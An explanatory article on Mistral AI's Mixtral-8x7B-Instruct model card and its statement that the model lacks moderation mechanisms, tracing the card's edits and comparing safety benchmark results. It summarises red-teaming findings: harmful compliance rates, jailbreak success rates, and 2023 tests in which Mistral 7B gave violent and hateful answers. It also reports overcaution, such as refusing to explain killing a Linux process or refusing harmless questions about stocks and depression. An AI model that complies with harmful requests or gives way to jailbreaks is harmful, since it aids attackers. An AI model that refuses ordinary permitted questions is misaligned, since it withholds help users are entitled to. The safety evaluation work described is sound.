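# The Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v0.1 Model Card and Its Statement That the Model Has No Moderation Mechanisms

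## The model, its card and where the disclaimer came from

Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v0.1 is a chat model that the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023 for anyone to download. On the model card, the web page that accompanies the download, Mistral wrote: "It does not have any moderation mechanisms." This is the second of three sentences under the heading "Limitations", which together make up the disclaimer. In the first, Mistral presents the model as a quick demonstration that its underlying model can easily be trained further to perform well. In the third, the company says it looks forward to working with the community on ways to make the model respect guardrails, so that people can use it where outputs need moderation.

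Mistral AI, whose registered office is in Paris, lists Arthur Mensch as chief executive in its *Legal notice*. It built its early reputation on models with open weights. A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. When a company publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, alter it or train it further. Most users of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, send text to machines the developer controls and receive text in return, so the developer can change the model or block a request at any time.

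Mistral put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Each model there has a repository, a folder of files with a record of every edit. One of the files is the model card, which describes the model, how to use it and its limits. Because the site keeps old versions, readers can work out roughly when a sentence was added to a card.

Mixtral came in two versions, base and instruct. Hugging Face describes the base model as trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on internet-scale data. A base model continues text and has not yet been trained to answer requests. The disclaimer concerns the instruct model, which is the same network after two further rounds of training. The first round, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on sample requests with good replies. The second, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of replies and trains the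 model towards the better one in each pair.

Developers can use that later training to make a model decline harmful requests. This is called safety tuning, and a reply that declines a request is called a refusal. Developers can also run a moderation filter, a separate program that checks requests or replies and blocks some of them.

### The release in December 2023

Mistral released the weights before explaining them. On 8 December it tweeted a link to a torrent, a file that people download in pieces from one another's computers instead of a central server. In *Mixtral of experts*, the programmer Simon Willison noted that the tweet had "no additional context" and called this a neat marketing trick that the company had used before. The 87-gigabyte torrent was named Mixtral-8x7b-32kseqlen, without the word "Instruct", which suggests that the first download was only the base model.

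Mistral AI's explanation followed on 11 December in the blog post *Mixtral of experts* (2023), which announced both versions under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. The Decoder's *Mixtral 8x7B is currently the best open source LLM* (2023) reported that the company announced new funding the same day, along with a paid service that let developers use its models without hosting them.

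Mixtral is a "sparse mixture of experts". An ordinary language model uses every parameter to process every token. In Mixtral, one part of each layer has eight versions, the "experts". For each token, at each layer, a small router network picks two of the eight, and the model adds their outputs. The eight experts share the rest of the layer, so the model has 46.7 billion parameters in total, not the 56 billion that the name "8x7B" might suggest. Only 12.9 billion are used for any one token, so according to Mistral AI, the model runs at the speed and cost of a 12.9-billion-parameter model.

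Mixtral's design saves computation but not memory, since all the experts have to be loaded. *Mixtral8x7B* (dsdanielpark, 2023), a blog page apparently copied from Mistral's documentation, lists a minimum of 100 gigabytes of graphics memory for Mixtral, compared with 16 for the company's earlier 7-billion-parameter model. The full-size Mixtral was therefore too large for an ordinary home computer, though a company or university laboratory could easily run it.

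Mistral reported that Mixtral matched or beat GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT's launch a year earlier, on most standard tests. It also reported that Mixtral beat Llama 2 70B, then the largest of Meta's open-weight models, on most benchmarks while generating text six times faster. It gave the instruct model a score of 8.30 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, and called that the best result of any open model. These were the company's own figures, but a later comparison supports the general picture. Epoch AI's *Mixtral 8x7B* places the model 5th of the 33 it tracked at the time of release. The model with the disclaimer was therefore one of the most capable that anyone could download at the time. By mid-2026 it ranked 204th of 248, and Mistral had retired it.

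The blog post is blunter about moderation than the card. Mistral wrote that developers who need strong moderation can prompt Mixtral to ban some outputs, or get the same effect with further preference training. The prompt is a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message to guide the model's behaviour. Without one, "the model will just follow whatever instructions are given". This predicts how the model will behave, whereas the disclaimer only describes something it lacks.

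Neither text explains why Mistral left moderation out, but the page by dsdanielpark does. It says the models are "not tuned for safety" because Mistral wants users to test and refine moderation for their own purposes, and it refers readers who want a safer model to a tutorial on guardrails. The page is a second-hand copy, so it is weak evidence of what Mistral published, but it is consistent with the blog post, which also leaves moderation to whoever builds the application.

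### Mistral 7B and the September 2023 episode

Mistral wrote the disclaimer's wording about ten weeks before Mixtral came out, for its first public model, Mistral 7B, which it also released by tweeting a torrent link. The fullest account, 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, dates the tweet to a Tuesday, which would be 26 September 2023. Epoch AI dates the model to the 27th.

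Within days, the AI safety researcher Paul Röttger published a list of 178 questions with the model's answers, and 404 Media, a technology news site, ran its own tests. Together they found that the model would readily discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing and ways to restore Jim Crow-style discrimination against Black people. It also gave instructions for suicide and for killing one's wife, and explained what a person needs to make crack cocaine and where to get it. The article doesn't give a count of harmful answers among the 178, so it shows that the model would produce such text but not how often.

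It also includes several refusals. The model gave seven steps for attacking a woman in the street, but declined to say how to beat one's wife and recommended a therapist. It explained why barring Jewish people from higher education would be wrong, yet gave detailed reasons when asked about the benefits of ethnic cleansing in the Yugoslav Wars. 404 Media concluded that Mistral's model did have restrictions, only fewer than others. A handful of single prompts is weak evidence for any pattern in what the model would refuse, but it shows that a model may sometimes refuse even when its maker reports no moderation mechanisms. The article is also unclear about which version gave the answers. It names Mistral-7B-v0.1, the base model, but the statement that Mistral later added is about Mistral 7B Instruct.

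Röttger's "biggest issue" with Mistral's release was that "safety was not evaluated or even mentioned in their public comms". This complaint was narrower than the headline, and he did not ask Mistral to withhold the weights in the remarks 404 Media printed. He said the company might have run no safety evaluations, or run some and chosen not to release them. If it had meant to share an unmoderated model, he said, it should have been explicit about that from the start. He thought Mistral had a greater duty to do so because it was well funded, many people were likely to use the model, and it was promoting the model as an alternative to Llama 2, for which Meta had made safety a key design principle.

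Mistral did not immediately answer 404 Media's request for comment. In a blog post accompanying the model, the company had called community-backed development "the surest path to fight censorship and bias" in a technology that would shape the future. Elsewhere on its site, it wrote that open models let public institutions and private companies audit AI systems for flaws and detect misuse, and that they are the best hope of spotting the growing volume of misinformation. 404 Media acknowledged open-source advocates' common argument that a language model mostly repeats what is already on the internet, but noted that a Google search for how to kill one's wife led first to a domestic violence hotline, while Mistral's model suggested poison or strangling.

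Mistral was defending the publication of weights, while Röttger was objecting to publishing them without mentioning safety, so one can accept Mistral's whole argument and still think Röttger was right. His list is a small example of the outside audit that Mistral said openness would allow, although anyone could put 178 questions to a closed model too. But such an audit comes after the release, when the first people to download the model already have it. Mistral released the model as a torrent, so nobody can withdraw or change the file as long as one person keeps sharing it. A warning that the company later puts on a web page does not reach the copies people have already downloaded.

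### The added paragraph

Using an archived copy of Mistral's site, 404 Media found that the company had added a three-sentence warning to the Mistral 7B release page at some point after Röttger's tweet. The later Mixtral disclaimer has the same wording, except that it changes the model's name and makes "moderation mechanism" plural. Mistral also put the statement on Hugging Face, with "mechanisms" in the plural, and 404 Media reported that this too was added after the initial release.

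Two versions of the Hugging Face card support that account. An early one, Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1*, survives on a mirror of the site. It is undated and covers the prompt format and the architecture, but it has no Limitations section. A fuller version survives in *Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1-GPTQ* by TheBloke (2023), a Hugging Face user who republished models in compressed form and pasted Mistral's card into his own. His copy includes the Limitations paragraph, and he last edited the file on 29 September, so Mistral added the paragraph within about three days of releasing the model.

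Röttger's criticism seems likely to have prompted the change, because Mistral also put the same paragraph, on the point he had raised, on its release page. The order of events does not prove this, since Mistral was making routine revisions to the card in the same days, including a new code example and a section on fixing an error message. The addition met half of his complaint. Mistral now told readers that the model was unmoderated, though it had not done so from the start, but it did not tell them whether it had evaluated the model's safety.

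The order was different with Mixtral. The earliest version of the instruct model's card that can be found, Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-8x7B*, already contains all three sentences. It is visibly a draft, with "Mistral" instead of "Mixtral" in the title and sample code that loads "Mixtral-7B-Instruct-v0.1", which is not the name of either product. The sample conversation, about a favourite condiment and mayonnaise recipes, is the one in the Mistral 7B card. Somebody at Mistral evidently used that older card as a template, and the Limitations paragraph was probably copied from it.

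This draft most likely dates from 10 December 2023, and it can hardly be much later than the 11th. It belongs to the repository's first pull request, a proposed edit that the owners can accept or reject. Hugging Face numbers pull requests in the order in which people open them, and LucileSaulnier (2023), a member of Mistral's team, opened and merged the second, *Update readme with tokenization instruction*, on 10 December. The first was therefore open by that day, at least one day before the blog post. People can add edits to a pull request after opening it, so some lines may be later. However, the draft warns that the model could not yet run in Hugging Face's standard software, and support for that software was added to the base model's repository, Mistral AI's *Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1* (2023), on 11 December.

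The history shown in LucileSaulnier's request includes five earlier edits to the card's file, and one of those versions may have lacked the disclaimer. Even so, Mistral had the disclaimer in a draft of the card at about the time it announced the instruct model, before any critic had access to that model to test it.

Mistral had done little to meet Röttger's other demand, for published safety evaluations. In its December blog post, it reported that the base model showed less bias than Llama 2 on BBQ and more positive sentiment on BOLD, both tests of social bias. The post included no results for the kind of question on Röttger's list, and no safety test results for the instruct model, to which the disclaimer applied.

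## What the card says and how it changed from 2023 to 2026

The instruct model's card has no safety test results either. Most of it is a guide to running the model. The latest version of Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mixtral-8x7B* is 223 lines long, and the Limitations heading is on line 216, after six code samples that load the model. Only the list of authors comes after the disclaimer.

### The parts of the card

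The file opens with metadata that Hugging Face uses to build the model's page. In it, Mistral listed the licence (Apache 2.0), five languages (English, French, German, Italian and Spanish), the base model and a sample question for visitors to try, "What is your favorite condiment?"

The card describes the model in two sentences that are actually about the base model. The title is "Mixtral-8x7B", without "Instruct", and the first sentence, which calls the model "pretrained", is also the first sentence of the base model's card. In the second, Mistral reports that Mixtral beats Llama 2 70B on most of the benchmarks it ran, but gives no scores and refers readers to the blog post for details.

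The "Warning" section is about software and does not mention what the model might write. Mistral explains there that the weights work with vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users, and with Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models. It adds that the files differ in format from those in the original torrent.

Mistral then sets out the instruction format, the exact pattern of markers that developers must put around each user message to avoid worse outputs. The format has places for user messages and model answers but none for a system prompt, although Mistral had recommended one in the blog post as a way to get moderation. Developers can put such text at the start of the first user message, but Mistral doesn't mention this in the card. In a list of Hugging Face discussion threads from about May 2024, one title is an error message about conversation roles having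 to alternate between user and assistant. Adding a separate system message could cause this kind of error.

Several of the card's code samples help people run the model on machines with much less memory than the full-precision version needs. They load each weight in 16, 8 or 4 bits instead of the default full precision, which makes the model smaller but somewhat less accurate. Mistral's documentation lists the memory needed as 94 gigabytes with 16-bit weights and 13 with 4-bit weights. The 4-bit figure looks like a mistake, because 47 billion weights at half a byte each take up more than 23 gigabytes.

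The card ends with the disclaimer and the names of 23 Mistral staff. It does not list intended or forbidden uses or describe the training data. It also omits the instruct model's two further rounds of training, so a reader cannot tell from the card whether Mistral had tried to make the model decline anything. At least one user wanted to know more and started a thread titled "Instruct-finetuning dataset" around April 2024.

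The card lists no forbidden uses, which fits the Apache 2.0 licence, since it does not restrict what people do with the software. But Mistral could have described what the model is suitable for without forbidding anything. It came closest in the disclaimer's third sentence, which implies that the model is not ready for settings where outputs need moderation. But Mistral phrased this as a hope for future work and did not advise against using the model in those settings.

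### The base model's notice

The base model has a separate card, which addresses moderation under the heading "Notice". In an early version, Mistral AI wrote that the model "is a pretrained base model and therefore does not have any moderation mechanisms". A base model has not yet been trained to answer requests, so readers would not expect it to decline any.

Mistral could not give that reason for the instruct model, which had gone through the kind of training that developers usually use to teach a model to refuse. The card doesn't directly give another reason, but it calls the model "a quick demonstration", which suggests that Mistral had not got round to adding moderation. The second-hand page by dsdanielpark instead presents the lack of safety tuning as deliberate. Both could be true, but Mistral would be more likely to add safety tuning to the next version if the model was an unfinished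 demonstration than if the company had chosen to leave moderation to its users.

The "quick demonstration" wording came from the Mistral 7B card, so it is weak evidence of what Mistral thought about Mixtral in particular. It is also somewhat inconsistent with the blog post, in which Mistral presented Mixtral Instruct as the best open model on a test of conversation.

### Which lines Mistral edited

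The earliest known draft of the card, which Mistral AI staff member diegolascasas edited in December 2023, is about 3 kilobytes long. The latest version is 8.7 kilobytes, but the disclaimer has not changed. The draft's title was misspelt, and its sample code called a function named "load_model" without defining or importing it, so anyone who copied the code would have got an error. Mistral soon replaced the code, corrected the title and fixed the spelling of a colleague's name in the list of authors.

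By July 2024 Mistral AI had added code at the top of the card, above the model's description, that uses the company's own software to split text into tokens and run the model. Mistral evidently cared about exact tokenization, because it also added a note inviting outsiders to correct the Transformers version until its results matched those of Mistral's software. The July copy's metadata also has a link to Mistral's privacy policy. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mixtral-8x22B*, which describes a larger base model, has the same link, so this was probably a change across the company's models rather than a response to anything about Mixtral 8x7B.

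The privacy line belongs to a form that Hugging Face can show before it lets anyone download a model. By September 2024, visitors to Mistral AI's page had to log in and agree to share their contact information. The requirement may be older, since a user opened a thread titled "Model gating?" in late April. After early July, jujutech reported in *No longer able to access* that an app could no longer reach the model without authentication. Someone replied that the cause was a "licensing update", but the licence in the card was Apache 2.0 both before and after. The privacy line was still in the card in 2026, but it only supplies text for the form, so it does not show whether Mistral still required one.

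The requirement to give contact details was the only change that affected who could get the model, and it had little to do with moderation. The notice on the page did not cover how people would use the model, and Apache 2.0 allows anyone to republish the weights elsewhere without requiring a form. Mistral AI put the same requirement on the Mistral 7B instruct model.

The dates of later edits are less exact. Hugging Face once listed the repository as last updated on 19 August 2024, and *collect*, a collection of models saved by the user LPFLEO, later showed 24 July 2025. These dates cover every file in the repository, not only the card. But the instruct card's latest edit most likely dates from 24 July 2025 as well, because the user who made it, juliendenize, also edited the base model's card on 23 and 24 July, according to Mistral AI's *Commit History* for that model. The instruct card's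 edit names vLLM as the model's library and turns off the option to try the model on its Hugging Face page.

Hugging Face also records which edit last changed each line of a file. In the record for Mistral AI's instruct card, every line of the disclaimer dates from the same early edit as the card's title. Eleven later edits account for other lines in the current text, all of them metadata, code or notes about software. One of these edits changed a single line of code, replacing "model" with "transformer" in a component's name. If someone had altered the disclaimer and then restored it, the record would normally show the later edit, so this is good evidence that Mistral did not change the disclaimer after the card's first days.

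Mistral was less careful with the prose. The card's "Warning" section still ends with the draft's sentence that the model "cannot (yet) be instantiated with HF", meaning that Hugging Face's library cannot load it. The same paragraph lists that library as compatible, and four code samples further down use it. The sentence had been out of date since about 11 December 2023, when Mistral added support for the library to the base model's repository. When Mistral added much of the loading code to the card, it also edited the line containing this sentence but left the sentence in. Mistral reused the warning in the Mixtral-8x22B card without that sentence.

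Mistral AI's card still had both the outdated sentence and the disclaimer in April 2026. The company left a plainly wrong sentence in place for more than two years, so it may not have reread the text. The disclaimer's continued presence is therefore not much evidence that Mistral reconsidered it and decided to keep it. This matters less for the statement about moderation mechanisms than for the rest of the disclaimer, because that statement describes a fixed set of weights and does not become false over time.

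The third sentence, about working with the community on guardrails, describes a plan that is now out of date. In November 2024, Mistral AI announced its own moderation filter in *Mistral Moderation API*. The filter is a language model trained to sort text into nine categories, and Mistral was already using it in its chat product, Le Chat. The company wrote that "system level guardrails are critical" to protecting the products that people build on its models. A developer who read in the card that Mixtral lacked moderation could have used this filter, but Mistral did not link to it when it edited the card in July 2025.

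### Proposals from outside Mistral

Anyone with a Hugging Face account can propose an edit to a model card. According to the line-by-line record, no edit that Mistral accepted changed the disclaimer, although the invitation in it might have been expected to prompt proposals.

Several proposals that Mistral left open might have changed the disclaimer. The largest, schuyler12's *Update README.md* of January 2024, would have removed 138 lines and added 20, probably replacing most of the card at the time. In February, frank76rm proposed deleting three lines in another *Update README.md*. These could have been the disclaimer, which takes up three lines in the file, but many other parts of the file are the same length. Neither user described the change or gave a reason for it. Most of the other proposals were small, such as the one-line changes from LPFLEO in December 2023 and alamati in March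 2024.

Mistral also left open proposals from a Hugging Face employee and a member of its own organisation on the site. In January 2024 the employee, davanstrien, proposed two lines of metadata in *Add MOE (mixture of experts) tag* that would have helped people find the model by its type. Mistral accepted a similar tag for the base model eight days later but left this proposal open. In July 2024 the Mistral member, pandora-s, proposed a much larger rewrite in *Update to all readmes to be up to date*, with 123 lines added and 143 removed. This proposal stayed open too. An unmerged edit to the instruct card is therefore poor evidence that Mistral objected to its content.

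The discussion threads also give a rough idea of what users cared about. The list from about May 2024 has 48 threads, and their titles are mostly about memory, running the model on several GPUs, cut-off answers and the length of text the model could handle. None of the titles mentions moderation, safety or guardrails. People may have discussed these topics under vaguer titles or elsewhere, but there is little sign that Mistral's invitation in the card started a conversation on the same page.

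### Copies elsewhere and the model's retirement

Many people used Mixtral through companies that hosted it, and not all of those companies repeated the disclaimer. Microsoft's Azure catalogue, which lists the model as Mistral AI's *mistralai-Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v01*, reprints all three sentences. They appear near the top of the page, much earlier than on Hugging Face, under the heading "Limitations and Biases", though they don't mention bias. The page, which Microsoft last updated in December 2025, still describes the two-year-old model as a "quick demonstration".

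NVIDIA's page for the model, *mistralai / mixtral-8x7b-instruct*, omits the disclaimer. NVIDIA notes that it did not develop the model and links to the Hugging Face card, so readers have to follow the link to learn that the model has no moderation mechanisms. The page does repeat Mistral's most favourable test results, and it explains the two further rounds of training that Mistral's card leaves unexplained.

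NVIDIA's terms of use refer to an "acceptable use policy", a list of uses that a company forbids, but do not make clear whose policy they mean. Mistral's card contains no such policy. NVIDIA's terms apply to people who use the model through NVIDIA, while someone who downloads the weights from Hugging Face gets only the Apache licence. The rules on use, like the warning about moderation, therefore depended on where a person found the model.

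The card's text spreads easily without anyone checking it, as some copies show. PaddleNLP, a software library, reprinted the card's code with its own name in place of Transformers. Dell's catalogue has Mistral AI's card for the base model, which still calls the model "Mistral-8x7B" in one sentence. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, lists 31 December 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff on its *Mixtral 8x7B Instruct* page. That date cannot be right, because it is three weeks after the release date on the same page. Mistral's card has no cutoff date.

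Mistral retired the model on 30 March 2025, according to its documentation, and recommends Mistral Small 4 for new products. The documentation still links to the weights of both versions, under the same licence. Mistral edited the Hugging Face card in July 2025, but the card does not mention the retirement. After that edit, LPFLEO's list showed about 775,000 downloads of the repository in a month. That count includes repeated downloads by automated systems, so the number of people was certainly much smaller. OpenRouter was still offering the model in 2026, with access due to end on 8 May.

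## What "no moderation mechanisms" means and how the model behaves in tests

Mistral did not define "moderation mechanisms" in the card. The term could cover safety tuning, a restrictive system prompt or a moderation filter. These differ in who controls them and whether they can be included in the model download.

Safety tuning changes the weights themselves, making the model more likely to refuse a harmful request than to answer it. Anyone who copies the weights therefore also copies this behavior. The weights contain no readable list of forbidden topics, so the practical way to find out whether a model refuses is to send it requests.

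The model processes a system prompt together with the user's message. A system prompt that tells the model to avoid harmful content makes refusals more likely without changing the model's weights. A developer can publish a recommended prompt with a model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it.

A moderation filter runs outside the main model and is often a language model itself. Developers can also offer filters for download, but anyone who has the main model's weights can run the model without one.

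A file of weights never includes a working filter, whether the model is Mixtral or Llama 2, which Meta did train for safety. If the disclaimer were only about filters, it would be true, but readers would learn almost nothing from it. It is informative if it means that Mistral did no safety tuning, and the phrase "not tuned for safety" in dsdanielpark's copy of the documentation supports that reading.

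### How training can teach refusals by accident

In its 2024 paper on Mixtral, Mistral AI gave almost no details of the data used in the instruct model's two rounds of training. It mentioned an instruction dataset for the supervised fine-tuning and a "paired feedback dataset" for the direct preference optimisation (DPO), but did not name either one.

Supervised fine-tuning makes each token of the sample replies more probable. If some of those replies are refusals, the model learns to refuse similar requests, whether or not the developer wanted that.

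For DPO, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the model as it was before this step and then trains the model to reduce the following quantity for each pair of replies:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives a reply, and p₀ is the probability from the frozen copy. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that affects how far the model moves away from the copy. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

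The DPO formula doesn't refer to safety. DPO makes refusals more likely if the people or programs that ranked the replies preferred a polite refusal over bomb-making instructions, and less likely if they preferred the instructions. Tedeschi, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *ALERT*, deliberately built a dataset that pairs a safe and a less safe reply to each of thousands of harmful prompts, but a general dataset could easily contain some such pairs by chance.

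Mixtral could also have learned to refuse from the answers of other companies' chatbots. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang et al., 2023) reports that the earlier instruct model was trained only on public datasets from Hugging Face. Developers often build such datasets partly from the answers of models like GPT-4, which refuse some requests. Mistral did not say whether it used similar data for Mixtral, so this is only a plausible explanation.

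### Does the model follow whatever instructions it gets?

Mistral AI warns in its blog post that Mixtral will follow any instructions unless a prompt tells it otherwise. Taken literally, this means the model will never refuse a request without such a prompt. Anyone with the weights can test this.

Mixtral Instruct refuses some harmful requests, even though its model card says it has no moderation mechanisms. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested the model on requests for things most people would not want a public model to do, such as writing malware or personalised disinformation. They wrote that Mistral had used "no specific safety measures" in training, but that the model did refuse direct requests for egregious behaviour. When they sent the requests without trying to trick the model, it complied with 47.2%.

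That average combines three kinds of request. Mixtral complied with 39.6% of the standard ones, which are short and self-contained, and with 81.5% of those that came with supporting text, such as a profile of a voter to mislead. Mazeika and colleagues included requests with supporting text because a search engine is little help with them, so Mixtral complied most often where its help would make the most difference.

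The remaining requests asked for copyrighted text, and 27.5% of them succeeded with Mixtral. A program counted a request as successful only if the reply contained the text, so a request could fail simply because the model had not memorised the book. Mixtral complied with about 54% of the other requests.

Zephyr's developers trained Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model with the same two methods Mistral used for Mixtral, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but aimed only at helpfulness. Zephyr complied with 84.9% of the standard requests, more than twice Mixtral's rate. The base models differ, but Mazeika and colleagues found that size made little difference to robustness within a family of models. The most likely reason for the gap is therefore that Mixtral's training data contained more refusals. Mazeika and colleagues also saw refusals in several other models whose developers had taken no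 specific safety measures, including SOLAR and OpenChat, so Mixtral's refusals were not unusual.

### Why ALERT gave such a different result

Tedeschi and colleagues got a much more favourable result two months later with ALERT, a set of about 15,000 plain prompts in 32 categories, from hate speech to tax evasion. About 10,000 come from a collection of messages people had written to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. The researchers generated the rest from templates and had a language model reword them. Meta's Llama Guard model classified each reply as safe or unsafe, and the score is the percentage of safe replies.

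Mixtral scored 98.22, close to GPT-4's 99.18 and above GPT-3.5's 96.95. Mistral 7B Instruct scored 75.45. Tedeschi and colleagues called Mixtral "much safer" and guessed that it had received much more safety tuning than the smaller model. It still counted as unsafe on their scale, which required a score of 99. It scored lowest on cannabis, at 72.50, a category where GPT-4 also did badly.

The table shows the share of harmful replies in both tests. The figures date from early 2024, so they compare Mixtral with the GPT-4 of that time.

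| Test | Mixtral Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT, plain prompts | 1.8% | 24.6% | 0.8% |
| HarmBench, standard requests | 39.6% | 44.7% | 6.9% |
| HarmBench, requests with supporting text | 81.5% | 86.4% | 21.0% |
| HarmBench, copyrighted text | 27.5% | 7.5% | 3.8% |

Some of the disagreement comes from the prompts. Many of ALERT's are crude questions or insulting statements about a group of people, and a model can respond safely to an insult by disagreeing with it. HarmBench requests specific pieces of work, so a model either attempts the task or doesn't. Phrasing also matters. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) found that Mistral 7B Instruct complied with 67% of harmful requests phrased as commands and 54% of the same requests phrased as questions.

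The judges also applied different standards. Mazeika and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if the model clearly tried to do the task, even if the resulting code would not work. Llama Guard checks for unsafe content, so it might not flag a clumsy attempt. Xie and colleagues measured how well automatic judges agreed with human labels of whether a model had done what was asked, on a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 100 (perfect agreement). Llama Guard 2, a later version of ALERT's judge, scored 39, HarmBench's judge scored 52.5, and a small model that Xie and colleagues trained for the purpose scored 81.

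Tedeschi and colleagues checked Llama Guard themselves and found that it agreed with people on 97 of 100 samples. They did not report how many of the 100 replies were unsafe. If nearly all were safe, Llama Guard could have agreed that often while missing many of the unsafe ones.

Mixtral did much better than Mistral 7B in ALERT but only slightly better in HarmBench. In ALERT's kidnapping category, for instance, Mixtral scored 98.00 and Mistral 7B scored 26.86. Differences in prompts and judging do not easily explain this, since each test used the same ones for both models. Mixtral may have learned to refuse obviously criminal questions while still complying with more specific tasks.

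The test set-up may also have affected the results. Tedeschi and colleagues ran a compressed copy of Mistral's model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v0.1-GPTQ, and compression can change a model's replies. Their sample prompts also begin with a general-purpose "Instruction" label instead of the markers that Mistral specifies in the card. Xie and colleagues found that leaving out the proper markers made Llama 2 and Google's Gemma comply with harmful requests more often, by 8 to 30 percentage points. They did not try this with a Mistral model, and the effect on Mixtral could have been the opposite.

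The guess about safety tuning is therefore weak, because it rests on one set of scores from a compressed copy of the model and conflicts with what Mistral wrote. As far as their paper shows, Mazeika and colleagues had no inside knowledge of the training either, but their description fits both Mistral's statements and the model's behaviour. Mixtral had learned some refusals, but probably nobody had set out to teach them systematically.

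### Harder prompts and other benchmarks

ALERT also has about 30,000 prompts that Tedeschi and colleagues altered to get around a model's refusals. Three kinds of alteration produced unsafe replies from Mixtral in 0.5% to 1.6% of cases. The most elaborate kind did so in 14.64% of cases, compared with 14.10% for GPT-3.5 and 7.56% for GPT-4, about half Mixtral's rate. In HarmBench, the most effective technique got Mixtral to comply 72.8% of the time.

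Mistral 7B gave unsafe replies to only 6.01% of ALERT's most elaborate prompts, a lower rate than GPT-4's and far lower than its own rate on the plain prompts. This probably doesn't mean that it was more robust, because a weak model can look safe by failing to understand what the user wants. When Xie and colleagues translated their requests into Malayalam, for example, Mistral 7B's compliance fell from 67% to 9%.

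Xie and colleagues found that the Mistral models were among the most compliant of the 56 they tested. The first version of Mistral 7B Instruct, for which Mistral originally wrote the disclaimer, complied with over 90% of the 440 requests. GPT-4o complied with 30% and Llama 2 70B with 12%. A reply counted as compliance if it gave substantial help, even with a warning or an apology.

A high refusal rate is not always desirable, though. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang et al., 2024) uses 5,694 prompts to cover 314 kinds of risk derived from government regulations and company policies. Refusal rates among the 22 models tested ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct, another open-weight model, to 89% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. But the risks include advice on law, medicine and finance, which the Claude 3 models refused less than 20% of the time. Many users would want such advice, so the overall rate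 depends partly on whose rules the researchers adopt.

Small differences between scores can also be due to chance. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticizes AIR-Bench for reporting refusal rates without confidence intervals. The same problem affects comparisons of the two Mistral models in HarmBench. The overall compliance rates were 47.2% for Mixtral and 45.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model, a difference of four replies on a test set of 320 text requests.

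### What a system prompt changes

The best evidence on how well Mistral's advice to add a system prompt works comes from tests of Mistral 7B. Jiang and colleagues recommended a four-sentence system prompt for that model, which includes the instruction "Avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content". They reported that the model declined all 175 of their unsafe prompts when given this system prompt. They did not report how many it declined without the system prompt, so their result does not show how much difference it made.

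*SIMPLESAFETYTESTS* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) compared Mistral 7B's replies with and without a system prompt. Paul Röttger, who had criticised Mistral in September 2023, was a co-author. The test used 100 prompts that nearly any model should refuse, 20 each on suicide, physical harm, illegal items, fraud and child abuse. Three trained people labelled every reply. Mistral 7B gave 49 unsafe replies without a system prompt and 10 with the prompt Mistral recommends.

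One sentence in the paper gives the first figure as 46, but the unsafe replies for the five topics (7, 8, 10, 13 and 11) add up to 49, so 46 is probably a mistake. With either figure, the prompt removed about four-fifths of the unsafe replies.

The remaining 10 are hard to reconcile with Mistral's perfect score. If the model gave unsafe replies to 10% of such prompts, the chance that it would decline 175 in a row would be about one in a hundred million. The two groups must have used prompts of different difficulty or judged the replies differently. The 10% figure is more trustworthy because Vidgen and colleagues published their prompts and described how they labelled the replies, while Jiang and colleagues said almost nothing about either.

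Jiang and colleagues also found that the prompt lowered Mistral 7B's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, from 6.84 to 6.58. Meta's safety prompt for Llama 2 lowered it to 6.38. In an example of needless refusal that Jiang and colleagues gave, Llama 2 with Meta's prompt declined on ethical grounds to explain how to kill (stop) a Linux process, while Mistral 7B with Mistral's prompt answered correctly.

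None of these figures is for Mixtral. A similar prompt would probably reduce its harmful replies too, since Vidgen and colleagues found that the average rate across the 15 models they tested fell from 25% to 16%. But the effect varied a great deal between models, and one, Dolly v2, became slightly worse.

### Filters from Mistral

Mistral also showed early on how developers could build a filter. Jiang and colleagues wrote a prompt that makes Mistral 7B classify a request or a reply as acceptable or as one of several kinds of harmful content. On their own test set, 99.4% of the texts the model classified as acceptable were acceptable, and it correctly classified 95.6% of all the acceptable texts. Developers could therefore use a model without moderation mechanisms as a filter by running it a second time to check the text.

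Filters did less well in independent tests. Vidgen and colleagues tested five filters on the replies they had labelled by hand, including one that used a moderation prompt from Mistral. The most accurate, a prompt for GPT-4, classified 89% of the replies correctly.

The moderation service that Mistral announced in November 2024 is a more developed version of the same idea, with a model trained specifically for moderation. It does not change Mixtral's weights, so someone who had downloaded the model a year earlier would see no difference unless they connected their own application to the service.

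### Hosted copies

People who tried Mixtral on a website were testing the model together with whatever the host had added. On 11 December 2023 VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked a copy hosted on Hugging Face how to make napalm. It refused, and VentureBeat concluded that that version had guardrails. This may be right, but Mazeika and colleagues later found that the model refuses some such requests by itself, so a single refusal does not show whether the cause was the weights, a system prompt or a filter.

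In a discussion thread titled *Mistral*, a user of HuggingChat, Hugging Face's chat website, had the opposite complaint, that Mixtral had begun refusing to answer harmless questions, such as which stocks to buy or how to cope with depression. The user suspected that the site had switched on a "safe mode" that altered the system prompt, because writing a different system prompt made no difference. Another user thought they had seen the same thing.

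They had no direct evidence of a hidden prompt, and a filter or some other change to the site could have had a similar effect. But the user had noticed the problem in Mistral 7B as well as in Mixtral. If two models become more cautious at about the same time, the cause is more likely a change to the website than to the weights.

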